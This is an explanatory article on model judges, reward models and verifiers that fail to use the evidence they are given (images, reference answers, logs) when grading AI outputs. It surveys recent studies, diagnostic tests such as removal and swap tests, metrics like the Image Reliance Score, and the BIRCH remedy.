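# Judges that ignore the evidence they are given when scoring AI outputs

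## What does it mean for a judge to ignore its evidence?

In AI development, a judge is a model that scores or ranks another model's output. It receives a task, the response it has to assess, and very often some evidence to check the response against, such as an image, a reference answer, retrieved documents or a log of what a program did. Many judges give much the same verdict whatever that evidence contains.

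*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a question asks for the name of the park in a photograph. One response admits that the photograph does not show the name. The other gives a name and claims it is inscribed on the bench, which it is not. Human annotators preferred the first response. A vision-language model (a language model that also takes images), given the same photograph and grading instructions, preferred the second. But when asked the question directly, the same model replied that the park's name could not be determined from the image. The model could get the relevant fact from the photograph, but its verdict did not reflect it.

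### What judges are for, and the forms they take

According to *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024), model judges arose because human grading is slow and expensive, and because older automatic measures, which count how many words a text shares with a reference text, miss qualities such as coherence. Benchmarks now rely on judges to grade free-form answers, and *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) notes that judges also monitor systems already in service. Developers train models on judges' verdicts too. In reinforcement learning, the judge's score is the reward, so the model shifts towards whatever scores well. Developers can use less compute with best-of-n, in which a system generates n responses and keeps the one the judge scores highest.

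A reward model is a judge trained to output a number. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual construction: take a language model, add a small linear layer on top of its final internal state, and read off a single score for a prompt and its response. The training data are preference pairs, each made of two responses to one task with a label for the better one. To turn such labels into a training signal, developers borrow the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. It gives each item i a positive strength p(i) and sets the probability that i beats j at p(i) / (p(i) + p(j)). Write each strength as e raised to a score r, and this probability becomes σ(r(i) − r(j)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model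 gives to the human choice:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the two scores are 2 and 1.

- If the chosen response has the 2, σ(1) ≈ 0.73 and the loss is about 0.31.
- If the rejected response has the 2, σ(−1) ≈ 0.27 and the loss is about 1.31.

A reward model's training loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same loss as scores of 2 and 1. A single score therefore can't be interpreted as a probability, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out. The loss also doesn't capture why the annotator preferred one response. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) calls this an ambiguity in each training example, because the label records which response was preferred but not which quality decided it.

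A reward model takes evidence as an additional input. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) build a reward model from InternVL2-8B, a vision-language model, by replacing the part that predicts the next word with a scoring layer. They use the loss above, with r(image, question, answer) in place of r(answer). This loss does not force r to vary with the image.

Some reward models learn from labels of right and wrong instead of preferences. Lambert distinguishes outcome reward models, which estimate the chance that a solution ends in the correct answer, from process reward models, which grade each step of the reasoning.

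A prompted judge needs no special training. A general language model receives the grading instructions, the task, the responses and any evidence, and gives a verdict. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, list the usual outputs: a score from 1 to 5, a choice between two responses, or an ordering of several. *RMGAP* (2026) documents a few ways to get a number from a model that generates text. One takes the log-probability that the model answers "YES" when asked whether a response is good. Another prompts the model for an integer from 1 to 10 and records a 5 if three attempts produce no readable score.

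The wording of the instructions can also let a judge follow most of them without consulting the evidence. Lambert reproduces a widely copied prompt in which the criteria are helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. Zou and colleagues observe that in a similar list, only accuracy requires the image; a judge can assess the other criteria from the text of the answers.

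A verifier decides whether a response is correct, commonly by comparing it with a reference answer supplied as the standard of correctness. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, write the verifier as a function of the question, the reference and the candidate answer. The verifier can sometimes be an ordinary program. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends such programs wherever a task permits, for example to check that a mathematical answer matches or that code passes its tests. A program that compares two strings always uses both, but it can reject a correct answer written in an unexpected notation. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) instead uses a language model as the verifier, both in training and on its benchmark, though a language model can ignore the reference.

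### What a judge may receive as evidence

Evidence here means whatever the judge gets, besides the task and the response, to check the response. A judge has to use different kinds of evidence in different ways.

| Evidence | What the judge can check with it | A change that ought to alter the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Image, video or audio | Claims about what it shows or contains | A different photograph, in which the response's claims are false |
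| Reference answer | Agreement with the stated standard | A reference that names a different person |
| Retrieved documents | Whether the sources support the response | A passage that now contradicts the main claim |
| Background information | What an unfamiliar term or event means | A definition that turns a harmless word into a code word for something forbidden |
| Tool outputs and execution traces | Whether an agent did what it reports | A log of failed tests in place of passed ones |
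| Files and the state of a machine | Whether the result exists | An empty folder where the finished file should be |

The last two rows apply to agents, which are models that act through software over many steps. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes judges that use their own tools to collect intermediate files, execution results and perceptual signals. The evaluator in the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) grades agents that operate a computer. It starts with the request, the grading criteria and a compact view of the records. It can then open selected steps, screenshots and tool results, or inspect the original machine by taking new screenshots and running read-only commands. Such a judge partly chooses its own evidence, so it can neglect a decisive screenshot by never opening it.

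Grading rules are closely related to evidence but serve a different purpose. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) split a safety verdict into two steps. The judge first works out what a request is about and how severe it is, for example by using an explanation that the invented slang word "alky" is a disguised term for alcohol. It then applies a policy to that reading, such as one that declares alcohol unsafe. A judge can fail at either step, but only a failure at the first concerns evidence.

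### A definition

A judge ignores its evidence when the evidence changes in a way that should change the verdict, but the verdict stays the same. Let J(x, y, e) be the judge's verdict on response y to task x given evidence e. If replacing e with e′ makes a different verdict correct, but J(x, y, e′) = J(x, y, e), the judge has ignored the evidence in that case.

Many changes to the evidence should leave the verdict the same. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) sets out two requirements for judges of images. The score should fall if the image is blacked out or replaced with an unrelated one. It should stay the same if the image's appearance changes but its content does not, or if a redundant caption is added. A judge whose scores change after every edit would meet the first requirement but fail the second, so it should not be described as paying attention to the evidence.

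An unchanged verdict is harder to interpret when evidence is removed than when it is replaced. A response that multiplies 7 by 8 and gets 54 is wrong with or without a photograph of the worksheet, so a judge that rejects it both times has made no mistake. Similarly, a judge that learned a slang word in training has no reason to change its verdict when given a definition. An unchanged verdict after removal is therefore reason to suspect that the judge ignored the evidence, but it is convincing only if the judge had no other way to reach the answer. This is why researchers use both removal tests, which take the evidence away, and swap tests, which replace it with evidence that calls for a different verdict.

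What a judge should do when the evidence is missing is also debatable. Lee, Park and Im expect a lower score, but a missing file doesn't make a correct response worse, and "cannot tell" would be a more accurate verdict. Many grading formats don't allow that verdict. One prompt in Zou and colleagues' study accepts only the letters A or B, so a judge that received no image would still have to pick a winner.

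The Bradley-Terry loss trains a reward model only on the difference between two responses' scores. Suppose each score is the sum of a part that depends on the question and answer and a part that depends only on the image. Changing the image changes every score, perhaps by a lot, but the image part is the same for both responses, so it cancels in the difference and the ranking stays the same. A change in the raw score is therefore poor evidence that the model has checked the responses against the image. If it has, the gap between the scores of a true response and a false one should change when the image does.

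### Four faults with the same symptom

The definition covers only the judge's behaviour. A verdict can stay unchanged for at least four reasons, and a fix for one may not help with the others.

The evidence may never have reached the judge. An upload can fail, a script can drop the attachment, or the log can omit the machine state that the verdict depends on. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes models that answer questions about an absent image by describing one in confident detail, with no sign that anything is missing. The paper studies question answering, but a judge with the same habit would produce a verdict that looks normal. Strictly speaking, such a judge has not ignored any evidence, so training it to weigh images better would not help. The first fix is to check that the file arrived. Developers can also train a model to refuse when its input is blank or wrong,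 as *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) does for models that answer questions, or let the judge fetch what it lacks, an approach that *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews.

A second possibility is that the judge received the evidence but could not read it. The text in a screenshot may be too small for the judge, or it may miscount the objects in a photograph. Park and colleagues call this insufficient perceptual capability. By their definition, the judge's own reading of the image contradicts facts that humans have verified, and the judge scores a response with a false description at least as high as the correct one. Fixing this requires a model that reads the evidence better, or evidence in a form the judge can handle, such as a transcript instead of a picture of text.

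The park example shows a different fault, in which the judge can read the evidence but gives it too little weight. Park and colleagues call this anchoring on the response. When asked directly, the judge describes the image correctly, but when it grades, it goes along with the response's description. The remedy has to make the judge use what it already sees when it scores, through training or through the order of work. Improving its perception will not fix this fault. *MJ1* (2026) changes the order of work. The judge writes down what the images show, breaks each response into separate claims, checks every claim against its notes, and only then applies the grading criteria and gives a score.

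Finally, the judge may read the evidence but overrule it using parametric knowledge, meaning what it learned in training. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee and colleagues replace the reference answer to a question with another name, Lando Norris. The candidate answer is also Lando Norris, yet the judge marks it incorrect. The error comes from the model's stored knowledge, rather than from something in the response, like the invented inscription in the park case.

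Alloula and colleagues suggest reading such conflicts as a Bayesian update in which the judge's firm prior belief barely changes. For example, a judge that puts the odds against a claim at 1,000 to 1, and treats the reference as 50-to-1 evidence for it, ends at 20 to 1 against and marks the claim wrong. That might be a sensible estimate of whether the claim is true, since reference answers do contain mistakes. But the judge's task was to report agreement with the reference, so its opinion of the claim is irrelevant. Lee and colleagues give practical reasons for holding judges to the reference: facts change after a model's training ends, accepted answers differ between regions, and some datasets contain counterfactual answers on purpose. This fault calls for a procedure that makes the judge compare the answer with the reference, ideally with a separate place to flag a reference that looks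 wrong. A more knowledgeable judge would not obviously help, because it has more beliefs that could conflict with the reference.

The judge's explanation is not enough to tell the four apart. In another of Zou and colleagues' examples, the question asks what is written at the top of the left page of an open book. The wrong response gives a photo caption and places the real heading on the right page. GPT-4o, as judge, preferred that response and explained that the heading was on the right page. But when GPT-4o was asked the question itself, it correctly placed the heading on the left. Its explanation had repeated the response's mistake, though on its own it looks like a simple misreading.

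Direct questions of this sort are the main diagnostic tool. Park and colleagues ask the judge about the image when it misranks the responses. They count the error as a perception failure if the judge answers incorrectly and as anchoring if it answers correctly. Lee and colleagues ask a judge for its own answer to the question, which shows whether the reference contradicts what the judge has stored. Neither probe is fully reliable. A model can sometimes guess the correct answer about an image from the wording of the question, so a perception failure gets counted as anchoring. A judge that reads a photograph well when asked one short question may also read it less well with two long responses in the same prompt, so how researchers classify an error can depend on how they ask the question.

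## How can one measure whether a judge used its evidence?

Direct questions can be used to diagnose one case at a time. To describe a judge as a whole, researchers change the evidence throughout a benchmark and measure how the verdicts change. They remove the evidence, swap it, or make harmless edits that should not affect the verdict. The formulas for these measurements are short, but a high or low value can have several causes.

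### Taking the evidence away

The simplest removal test compares accuracy. For judges that pick the better of two responses, Zou and colleagues define the Image Reliance Score:

IRS = accuracy with the image − accuracy without the image

Accuracy here means the share of pairs on which the judge agrees with the human label. If a judge agrees on 66 of 100 pairs when it sees the image and on 65 when it doesn't, its score is 1 percentage point.

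Because the formula subtracts two totals, changes in opposite directions cancel. Suppose that in 100 pairs the image changes 20 verdicts, correcting 10 and making 10 others wrong. The score is zero even though 20 verdicts changed. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, prove that the accuracy gain can never exceed the share of verdicts that change, because only changed verdicts affect the difference, each by at most one case. A large reliance score therefore shows that the image changed many verdicts, but a small score doesn't show that it changed few.

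One can also report the share of changed verdicts without extra runs. That share needs its own baseline, because some judges change their verdict when given the same input twice. If that happens on 15 of 100 pairs, 20 changes after removal are little sign that the judge used the evidence. *MJ1* avoids the cancellation by comparing whole distributions of scores. It counts a judge as failing if its accuracy is above chance but its scores for a given case are distributed about the same with and without the image.

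Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, point out two more cases in which an accuracy difference fails to show that a model used an image. In the first, a model relies on the image but misreads it. It is wrong with the image and probably wrong without it, so the difference is zero. In the second, a model decides whether a caption fits a picture. If it correctly rejects a caption about a cat for a photograph of a dog, it will reject the caption again when the photograph is blank. Both verdicts count as correct, so the photograph appears unused. The same problem arises with verifiers, which should reject a response that the evidence contradicts and may well reject it when given no evidence.

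A low score can also be harmless. Meivar, Perek and colleagues (2026) note in *Ill-Posed by Design* that when several cues support the same answer, removing one may change nothing. In *ProofPatch* (2026), for example, a judge checks whether a theorem written for the proof checker Lean matches its informal version. Adding formal evidence to the prompt left accuracy about the same (0.845 without, 0.840 with), because the judge already caught most of the errors that the evidence exposes.

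The result also depends on how the image is removed. A judge may react to a black rectangle simply because it is an unusual input. Khanbayov and Kurban tested four proprietary judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash). On average, these changed their verdict in 77% of cases when the image was blanked, but in only 57% when it was replaced with an unrelated image. Four open-weight judges showed the opposite pattern, with 24% for blank images and 41% for unrelated ones. A strong reaction to a blank image therefore shows that the judge noticed an image was missing, but not that it checks what an image contains.

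A judge forced to choose without evidence will match some labels by guessing. An option to abstain helps, but judges don't always take it. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) gave judges 300 claims along with passages written for other claims. A judge with 9 billion parameters still gave a verdict on 43 of them, and one with 27 billion did so on 21. Of the smaller judge's 43 verdicts, 33 matched the verdicts it gave with the proper evidence, so it was probably drawing on stored knowledge or on the wording of the claim. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) had judges list the evidence for and against a claim before ruling. When two open-weight judges gave one-sided verdicts on claims with conflicting evidence, their own lists included evidence for the other side in 27 of 58 cases for one judge and 13 of 37 for the other.

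### Changes that should lower a score, and changes that should not

For judges that give a score, Lee, Park and Im compare the score y on the proper input with the score y′ after a change. Their measure for damaging changes is Bias-Deviation:

BD = average of (y − y′)+ / (y − 1), over cases where y > 1

The plus sign means a rise counts as zero. The denominator is the largest fall possible on a scale that starts at 1, so a fall from 9 to 5 gives 4/8 = 0.5. The measure is applied to five changes: a black image, an empty question, both at once, an unrelated image and an unrelated question.

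Bias-Conformity is for the harmless changes. With S as the top of the scale:

BC = average of 1 − |y − y′| / max(y − 1, S − y)

On a 10-point scale, a move from 9 to 8 gives a Bias-Conformity of 1 − 1/8 = 0.875. Neither Bias-Conformity nor Bias-Deviation is very informative alone. A judge that gives every response a 7 has a perfect Bias-Conformity of 1 and a Bias-Deviation of 0, while a judge that drops from 9 to 1 after any edit has the reverse. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) also requires both sensitivity and stability, for questions about visual illusions.

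Bias-Deviation's formula has two weaknesses. A one-point fall counts as 1.0 if it is from 2 to 1 but 0.11 if it is from 10 to 9. Rises count as zero, so random changes in score look like sensitivity to the evidence. If a judge's score moves from 7 to 5 or from 7 to 9 with equal chance, whatever the edit, half the cases contribute 2/6 and the rest nothing. Its Bias-Deviation is then about 0.17 even though it never used the evidence. Running the same formula on harmless edits would give a baseline to subtract. Bias-Deviation is also computed on one response at a time, so it doesn't show whether the ranking of two responses changed.

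### Swapping the evidence

Lee and colleagues, in their study of reference answers, build four cases from each question. There is an original reference and a swapped one, and a candidate answer to match each. A judge should mark the two matching pairings correct and the other two incorrect. The Reference-Polarity Accuracy Gap is then

RPAG = accuracy with original references − accuracy with swapped references

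With 100 questions, the judge gives 200 verdicts under each kind of reference. If 196 are right with the original references and 140 with the swapped ones, the gap is 98% − 70% = 28 percentage points. But a judge that marks every answer correct is right half the time with both and has a gap of zero, so any report of the gap has to include both accuracies.

A large gap might only mean that odd references confuse the judge. To check, Lee and colleagues found questions on which the judge's own answer differed from the dataset's, and used the judge's answer as the swapped reference. The gap almost disappeared, which suggests that it arises when the reference conflicts with the judge's stored knowledge.

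A swap test can mislead if the swaps are poorly chosen. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) swaps the legal authority a model must apply. Two authorities can legitimately lead to the same outcome, so its cleaner measure keeps only the cases where the correct outcome differs. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) warns against replacing the claim together with the evidence, because a model can then follow the new claim without reading anything else. The new evidence may also fail to support its new label. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026), annotators checked 100 rewritten passages and found that the label matched the text in 88% of them. Unless the mismatched passages are removed, a perfect judge would seem to fail on about 12 of the 100.

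Khanbayov and Kurban raise a deeper problem: the judge may not see the edit. They start from a written solution that makes one false claim about an image, for example about the height of a bar in a chart. They edit the image so that the claim becomes true, and as a control they re-encode the original image without changing its content. Their Verdict Grounding Score is

VGS = share of verdicts that change after the edit − share that change after re-encoding

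A judge that never looks at images gets zero, but so does one that looks and misses the edit. A second measurement on the unedited image can tell them apart. The judge scores the correct solution and the false one, and the detection rate is the share of cases in which the correct one scores higher. If the two texts are equally plausible, a judge that can't see the image will manage this at most half the time. Under further assumptions, chiefly that the verdict depends on one visual attribute, subtraction gives the judge's loss of reading accuracy on edited images:

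loss = detection rate − VGS − share that change after re-encoding

For VisualPRM-8B, a process reward model from 2025, the averages were 0.85, 0.57 and 0.03, so the loss was 0.25. In 6 of 36 combinations of judge and dataset, the VGS was below 0.20 even though the detection rate was above one half. An auditor who used the swap score alone would have wrongly concluded that those judges ignore images.

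The most extreme case was Llama-3.2-11B-Vision on 22 science questions, where it detected every false claim but never changed its verdict after an edit. Khanbayov and Kurban also report that scores on this dataset moved without crossing the threshold between one verdict and another, so the judge may have read the edits correctly even though its verdicts didn't show it. The samples were also small. By their formula, about 880 cases are enough to guarantee an estimate within 0.1 of the true VGS with 95% confidence, but their two larger datasets had 100 and 104. The formula is conservative, but differences of a few points between judges on samples this small shouldn't count for much.

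### When the labels can be guessed

Long before researchers used models as judges, their standard check for ignored inputs was the partial-input baseline, a classifier trained on only part of the input. If it beats chance, the rest of the input isn't always necessary for predicting the label. *Perceptual Score* (Gat, Schwartz and Schwing, 2021) reviews several examples. In visual question answering, the answer can often be guessed from the question alone. For instance, "2" is a good guess for "how many" questions. In natural-language inference, where a model decides whether a premise supports a hypothesis, the wording of the hypothesis correlates with the label. In fact checking, the equivalent classifier gets only the claim, without the evidence passages.

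Such a baseline measures only the dataset, so it can't show whether a particular model takes the shortcut when given the full input. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to judges by predicting a judge's verdicts instead of the true labels. A classifier that saw only the grading criterion, and not the response, predicted the verdicts of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct better than chance. This doesn't prove that the judge ignored the responses, because some criteria are harder to satisfy and a fair judge would fail more responses on them. The paper therefore adds a swap test, which pairs a response written to satisfy the criterion with one written to violate it. The judge reversed its verdict as it should in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. Faulty pairs probably explain some of the failures, because Mistral-7B, a small model, wrote the responses.

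The same reasoning applies to the Image Reliance Score. If the human labels can be guessed from the text, an image adds little accuracy even for a judge that uses it. To address this, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o pick the more informative response in each pair without the image, then split their benchmarks by whether humans had preferred that response or the other one. Every judge had higher image reliance on the pairs where humans preferred the other response. A single score for a whole benchmark therefore depends partly on how many pairs fall into each group.

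Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, also found evidence that the items matter across models, though in question answering rather than judging. Zhang blurred the part of the image that each question asks about and measured how much the model's next-word probabilities changed. Across six models and three benchmarks, they barely changed on 40% to 97% of the samples. The models tended to be insensitive on the same samples, with an average rank correlation of 0.40 between pairs of models. This shows that a low score partly reflects the questions, though a good deal still depends on the model.

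Zhang also argues that the information reaches the model's image encoder without affecting the output. On 83 insensitive samples, a simple classifier reading the encoder's output could tell blurred images from clean ones 72% to 79% of the time, while the model's top word changed on only 2% to 11% of the samples. I would be cautious about this inference, because blur can be detectable without hiding the answer. A blurred dog is often still recognisable as a dog, and then the answer should stay the same. The result also depends heavily on how much of the image is blurred. When Zhang blurred the whole image for Qwen3-VL-8B, the insensitive share fell from about 42% to 6%.

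### Dividing the credit between inputs

Gat and colleagues' perceptual score measures how much accuracy a model loses when one of its inputs is shuffled. Each test item keeps its question but receives the image from another item, chosen at random, and the loss in accuracy is divided by a normalising factor. Suppose accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, and always guessing the most common answer would give 50%. Dividing by the gap between that 50% and perfect accuracy gives 20/50 = 0.40, which helps in comparing tasks. Dividing by the model's original accuracy gives 20/80 = 0.25, which helps in comparing models on one task. Shuffling avoids blank images, but a random image sometimes supports the same answer. Hu, Li and Zhou (2022) show in *SHAPE* that replacements from the same class and from other classes push the score in opposite directions, and they report the two separately.

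Hu and colleagues' own measure uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings. Each member's share is the average of what they add across all the orders in which the members could join. Suppose a judge is right on 80% of pairs when given both text and image, 75% with text alone, and 50%, the rate expected from guessing, with the image alone or with neither.

- Image: ½ × [(80 − 75) + (50 − 50)] = 2.5 points
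- Text: ½ × [(80 − 50) + (75 − 50)] = 27.5 points

The two add up to the 30 points that the judge gains over guessing. Hu and colleagues also divide by the full accuracy to compare models. For judges, though, the image's Shapley value is just half the Image Reliance Score, because a judge given the image without any responses has nothing to judge, so its accuracy is always at chance. Opposite changes therefore cancel in the Shapley value too.

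Parcalabescu and Frank measure how much a model relies on the image without using its accuracy, so their method works even when the model is wrong. They compute a Shapley value for each word and each image patch, which measures how much that word or patch moves the model's output, and add up the absolute values so that opposite effects don't cancel. If the patches total 0.2 and the words 0.6, the visual share is 25%. But this share doesn't show whether the image moved the verdict in the right direction, and nobody knows what share a good judge should have when it reads two long responses and one picture.

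Percentage shares also have no clear meaning when an input makes a model perform worse, because its contribution is then negative. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) found negative Shapley values for audio in several models, including Gemini 2.5. *Lluna* (2026) adds that Shapley values describe how one trained model uses its inputs and don't predict what would happen if developers retrained it without one of those inputs.

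### Attention weights and other internal evidence

Language models process text and images as tokens, which are pieces of words or patches of a picture. Components called attention heads assign weights to the tokens and mix their contents according to those weights. The total weight on image tokens is an appealing but questionable measure of how much the model relies on the image. *Look on Demand* (2026) uses roughly this reasoning to conclude, from the higher attention on text, that image tokens have limited influence on the prediction.

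An attention weight shows how much of a token goes into the mixture, which may differ from how much the token affects the answer. Parcalabescu and Frank compare it to a pinch of salt, a small part of a dish that changes the taste a lot. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, tested the idea on ten models that had to name the main object in a picture. They repeatedly cut groups of heads off from the image and used linear regression to estimate each head's contribution to the answer. A head's contribution didn't necessarily match its attention to the image. The match was better for individual image tokens, but many tokens with high attention were unnecessary.

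Cutting connections can give misleading results. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, Kim and colleagues found that in 80% of cases no single head accounted for more than 5% of the change in output, probably because other heads compensate. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that the damage from blocking a path doesn't establish that the model normally uses that path. The paper relies mostly on transplanting internal states from a run on a different input, which amounts to a swap test inside the model.

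Internal measurements are more useful for the narrower question of whether the model picked up the relevant fact at all. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) takes questions that a model answered wrongly and tests whether a detector can recover the necessary object and attribute from the model's internal representations. The detector scored 0.95 on LLaVA and 0.91 on Qwen, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A similar detector for judges could help distinguish evidence that a judge could not read from evidence that it read but did not use, though only for models whose internals researchers can access.

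### Tests that would separate the four faults

None of these measures identifies a fault alone, but running four tests on the same cases would come close. In the first, the judge copies out a random code placed in the evidence, in large print if the evidence is an image. In the second, it answers a direct question about the evidence, with no responses in the prompt. The third and fourth swap in new evidence that contradicts a claim in the response. The third uses an invented subject, such as a fictional company, about which the judge can't have any stored belief. The fourth uses a familiar subject, and the new evidence also contradicts the answer the judge gives when it has no evidence.

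| Fault | Copies the code | Answers the direct question | Follows a swap on an invented subject | Follows a swap against its own belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence never arrived | No | No | No | No |
| Judge can't read the evidence | Yes | No | No | No |
| Judge anchors on the response | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Judge overrules the evidence | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The direct question has to cover both the original and the swapped evidence, because the judge may read one and miss the edit in the other. Each case also needs a repeat run and a harmless edit, to show how often the verdict changes when it shouldn't. The judge must also be able to answer "cannot tell". A judge can have several faults at once, and an early failure in the table hides the later ones. For example, if replacing a screenshot with a transcript makes the evidence readable, the two swap tests must be rerun.

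## Do judges that are shown an image look at it?

In April 2026, Zou and colleagues published a removal test of six vision-language models as judges. The judges picked the better of two responses to a question about an image, in pairs from two benchmarks with human labels. MLLM-as-a-Judge has 7,756 pairs on tasks such as captioning, mathematics and reading text in photographs. VL-RewardBench has 1,247 pairs, and its makers kept only cases that several small models got wrong. Some of the human labels were wrong. In one case, the annotators had preferred a response that counted a single track in snow that plainly had several. Zou and colleagues corrected the errors they found before running the test.

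| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge, with image | Without | VL-RewardBench, with image | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5% | 65.5% | 61.1% | 57.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9% | 64.9% | 56.3% | 53.7% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 65.3% | 62.5% | 59.5% | 55.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B | 65.4% | 65.5% | 56.0% | 54.1% |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 59.0% | 60.0% | 48.8% | 46.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 56.2% | 53.3% | 44.8% | 42.6% |

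Seeing the image raised GPT-4o's score on MLLM-as-a-Judge by about 1 percentage point, and no judge gained as much as 3. Two of the LLaVA models scored slightly higher without the image. On VL-RewardBench, the image raised scores by 1.9 to 4.0 points.

A small gain from adding the image doesn't prove that the judge ignored it, particularly when the labels can be predicted from the text alone, as they often can on MLLM-as-a-Judge.

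### A preference for the fuller response

Zou and colleagues call a response informative if it goes well beyond a minimal reply, for example by adding explanations, facts or context. GPT-4o labelled the informative response in each pair using only the text. Humans who did the same task on 100 pairs from each benchmark agreed with GPT-4o on 91% of the pairs from one benchmark and 94% from the other.

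Human annotators preferred the more informative response in about 68% of the MLLM-as-a-Judge pairs. In the other 32%, they preferred the less informative one, usually because the other response contained something false. When GPT-4o judged the pairs, it agreed with the humans on 85.3% of the first group and 26.3% of the second. Zou and colleagues call this difference, here 59 points, informativeness bias.

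The overall accuracy of such a judge depends on how many misleading pairs the benchmark happens to contain:

- With 32% misleading pairs, it is 0.68 × 85.3 + 0.32 × 26.3 ≈ 66.4%.
- With 50%, it is 0.50 × 85.3 + 0.50 × 26.3 = 55.8%.

GPT-4o would do no better than chance if about 60% of the pairs were misleading. On the misleading pairs alone, it picks the wrong response nearly three times in four.

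By these figures, a rule that always picks the more informative response, without using the image, would score about 68% on MLLM-as-a-Judge. Zou and colleagues tested eight judges with the image, and none reached 68%. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest with 67.6%. A score in the high sixties on this benchmark is therefore not evidence that a judge used the image.

The other judges had the same weakness to different degrees. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right on 79.9% of the pairs where the fuller response was better and 39.3% of those where it was worse. Llama 3.2 Vision 90B was right on 82.2% and 29.3%. Phi-4-multimodal, a small open model from Microsoft, had the smallest gap between the two accuracies, at 29.5 points, but a judge can have a small gap because it is bad at both kinds of pair, and Phi-4-multimodal's overall accuracy was only 59.2%.

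Judges are known to favour long responses, and informative responses tend to be long. To separate the effect of informativeness from that of length, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o pad the shorter response with repetition, without adding information, and kept only the pairs whose lengths were within five words of each other. GPT-4o's informativeness bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 40.6 to 33.7. So length explains part of the preference for informative responses, but most of it remains when the lengths match.

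Errors in the human labels probably inflate the gap too. Suppose the fuller response is really worse in 25% of pairs, and annotators mislabel 10% of all pairs at random. They would then label 30% of all pairs as misleading, 22.5% correctly and 7.5% wrongly. A perfect judge would score 75% on that group and about 96% on the other, a bias of 21 points. But no plausible amount of noise would bring a good judge down to 26%, particularly after a round of corrections.

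Removing the image increased informativeness bias for every judge, by up to 18.6 points. The judges evidently use the image to reject some false details, but far too few.

As the park example showed, failure to recognize what is in the image doesn't explain all of these errors. Phi-4-multimodal likewise preferred a response that called a black laptop silver, although its own description of the picture said the laptop was black. Zou and colleagues conclude from several such cases that judges often contradict their own answers, but they don't report a rate, so the cases show only that this happens.

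### Correcting the responses before comparing them

GPT-4o became a slightly worse judge overall when Zou and colleagues had it write down its own answer first and use that as the reference answer. This is an obvious remedy to try for a judge that can answer the question but doesn't apply its answer when grading.

| GPT-4o's procedure | All pairs | Fuller response is better | Fuller response is worse |
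|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judging | 66.5% | 85.3% | 26.3% |
| Own answer as reference | 65.1% | 80.7% | 31.8% |
| BIRCH | 75.8% | 90.1% | 45.3% |

The self-written reference helped on misleading pairs but did more harm on the rest, which are more numerous. A short answer leaves out most of what is in the picture, and the judge treats any detail missing from that answer as an error. For example, one question was which country a map highlights. The map highlights both Australia and New Zealand, but Llama 3.2 Vision's own answer mentioned only New Zealand, so the model rejected the response that named both. Captions can also leave out the relevant detail, because the judge writes them before it has considered which details are in dispute. The caption for the photograph of the park didn't mention whether a name was visible, so the judge still accepted the invented name.

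BIRCH, the procedure that Zou and colleagues propose, starts from the responses instead.

1. The judge revises each response against the image. It corrects what is wrong and removes claims that the image can't support, leaving a note on what it removed and why. In one example, "Boeing 747" becomes "a commercial airliner", with a comment that the exact model can't be confirmed.
2. It merges the two revised responses into one text, called the anchor, which keeps every detail that survived.
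3. It receives the image, the question, both original responses and the anchor, and picks the better response.

The anchor now covers every claim in either response, whether confirmed, corrected or struck out. The judge no longer treats a true detail as invented just because it had not generated that detail itself. This is why accuracy rose on both kinds of pair, not only the misleading ones.

BIRCH raised the eight judges' scores by 2.6 to 9.8 points on MLLM-as-a-Judge and by 2.6 to 5.8 points on VL-RewardBench. Llama 3.2 Vision 90B gained the most, rising from 65.3% to 75.1%. LLaVA-1.5 and 1.6 gained the least, as one would expect if the method depends on the judge's ability to correct the responses. GPT-5 rated the anchors and the original responses for correctness. Gemini 2.5 Flash's anchors averaged 4.4 and LLaVA-1.5's averaged 3.7, compared with 3.1 and 3.2 for the original responses.

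The first two steps happen in a single call to the model, so the procedure needs one extra call per pair. On one A100 graphics processor, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 took 7.5 seconds per pair instead of 3.9. Roughly doubling the running time hardly matters for a benchmark that runs once, but it could matter in training, where a judge may grade millions of responses.

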